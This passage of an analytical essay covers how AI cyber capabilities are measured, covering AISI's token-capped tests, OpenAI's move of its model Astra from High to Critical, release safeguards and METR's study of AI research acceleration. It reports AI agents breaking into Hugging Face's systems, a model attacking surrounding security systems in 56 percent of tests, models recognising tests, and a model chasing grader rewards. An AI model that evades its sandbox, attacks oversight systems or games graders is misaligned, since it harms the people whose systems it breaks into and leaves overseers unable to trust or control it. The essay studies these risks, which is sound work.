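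AISI's suite was near its ceiling too. Its longest task takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, because without the limit success rates are too high to measure a horizon.

The limit makes models comparable, but it may also make the index hyperstable, with the measured horizon growing more slowly than the true one. AISI notes that recent models gain disproportionately from larger budgets, so a fixed limit hides more of a new model's ability than of an old one's. Among these capability tests, this is the closest parallel to the cod catch rate. One large difference is that AISI chose the distortion, described it and ran a separate test that was less subject to it.

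That test uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks without active defences, and allows up to 100 million tokens. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one network in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second network in 3 of 10. No model had solved the second network before, including an earlier version of Mythos Preview, so results can jump between versions of one model as well as between releases.

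### OpenAI's path from High to Critical

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into levels under its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. In cybersecurity, it defines "High" as the ability to develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. A zero-day exploit breaks into software through a flaw that its makers do not yet know about. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity.

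"Critical" is the next level. A model reaches it in either of two ways:

- Without a person's help, it finds unknown flaws of every severity in many critical systems that are hardened against attack, and builds working exploits for them.
- It devises and carries out novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a general goal.

On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. The company had come to that conclusion the night before, from evaluations over the previous few days. On 1 September, 25 days after the announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the level. The step from High to Critical took about seven months.

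ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits, also hit its ceiling when Astra scored 100 percent. OpenAI worried that the answers were in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. On this test, Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by a wide margin and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then watched Astra attack outside targets that OpenAI describes as hardened. It built a chain of exploits that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer, and it turned an ordinary account on an operating system into one with full control.

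The experts' findings were stronger evidence than any score, because a working exploit is an example of the capability the threshold describes. Fisheries scientists had no equivalent, since they could not look at the whole stock. A failure to find an exploit is weaker evidence, because the model may still be able to build one with better prompts or more time. This is why OpenAI's first finding in August was only that it could not rule the level out.

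The cyber record is a good reason to doubt any general claim that AI measurements hide thresholds. AISI's scores and its estimate of the growth rate both rose, and OpenAI found that its model had reached the threshold before releasing it. But the warning was short, and it came from tests on a model that already had the ability. No published trend had shown months ahead that the company's next model would be Critical.

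### Releases after the threshold

OpenAI slowed training before the final designation. After a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it paused some frontier training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger controls. The company kept its larger training runs on hold for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

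In the September announcement, OpenAI judged that the new safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and that it could release Astra. Only a small group of testers would get the advanced hacking abilities at first. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also stop legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

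The case for release rested partly on how Astra behaved in tests. OpenAI built tests, based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. Because models can recognise tests, Astra's result is weaker evidence than the capability results, which a model cannot produce by behaving well.

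On 5 November OpenAI launched a specialised model, which its *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. They also used it to develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The previous model in the line was rated High. OpenAI gave the new one to selected customers for authorised security work and planned to extend it to all approved customers of that programme within weeks.

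By late November OpenAI had also released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI researcher saying it was available for $20 a month. He thought the model was very capable but "pretty misaligned", and that it tended to pursue what an automated grader would reward. The Critical threshold had delayed OpenAI's work and narrowed access to the most dangerous abilities, but models of this class still reached the market.

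### What a risk threshold marks

Nothing in the published cyber trend suggests that models began to behave differently when Astra became Critical. On a steady trend, the crossing date depends on where the developer sets the threshold. If the capability doubles every 4.7 months, the same series of models crosses a threshold half as high 4.7 months earlier. The definition of Critical also contains words that need judgement, such as "many" and "hardened". Developers can change their thresholds, as DFO did when it lowered its limit for northern cod.

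The Hugging Face break-in in July shows that serious harm can occur before a model reaches a developer's risk threshold. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, and Astra was not involved. Retrospective tests led OpenAI to believe that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. The harm therefore depended on the agents' environment and safeguards as well as their capabilities.

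AI research may contain a threshold in the stricter sense, a level beyond which the research process itself behaves differently. If AI models speed up the work of building better models, each improvement could speed up the next. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of this work. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company appeared to have crossed it already, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

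She was responding to a study by her colleagues, who worked with Anthropic's internal data from August to October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI and was sure that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

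Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The measured acceleration was also larger with unreleased models included, at 1.9 times compared with the 1.7 times Anthropic had published earlier, so people who saw only public models had an outdated estimate.

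Like METR's original tasks, the index behind these figures measures work that is easy to check. METR warned that the index might therefore exaggerate the real improvement. If choosing good research questions is what holds the work back, scores on checkable tasks could keep doubling without much effect on the pace of research. If models then became good at choosing questions too, the pace could rise quickly while an index built only from checkable tasks might show little change.
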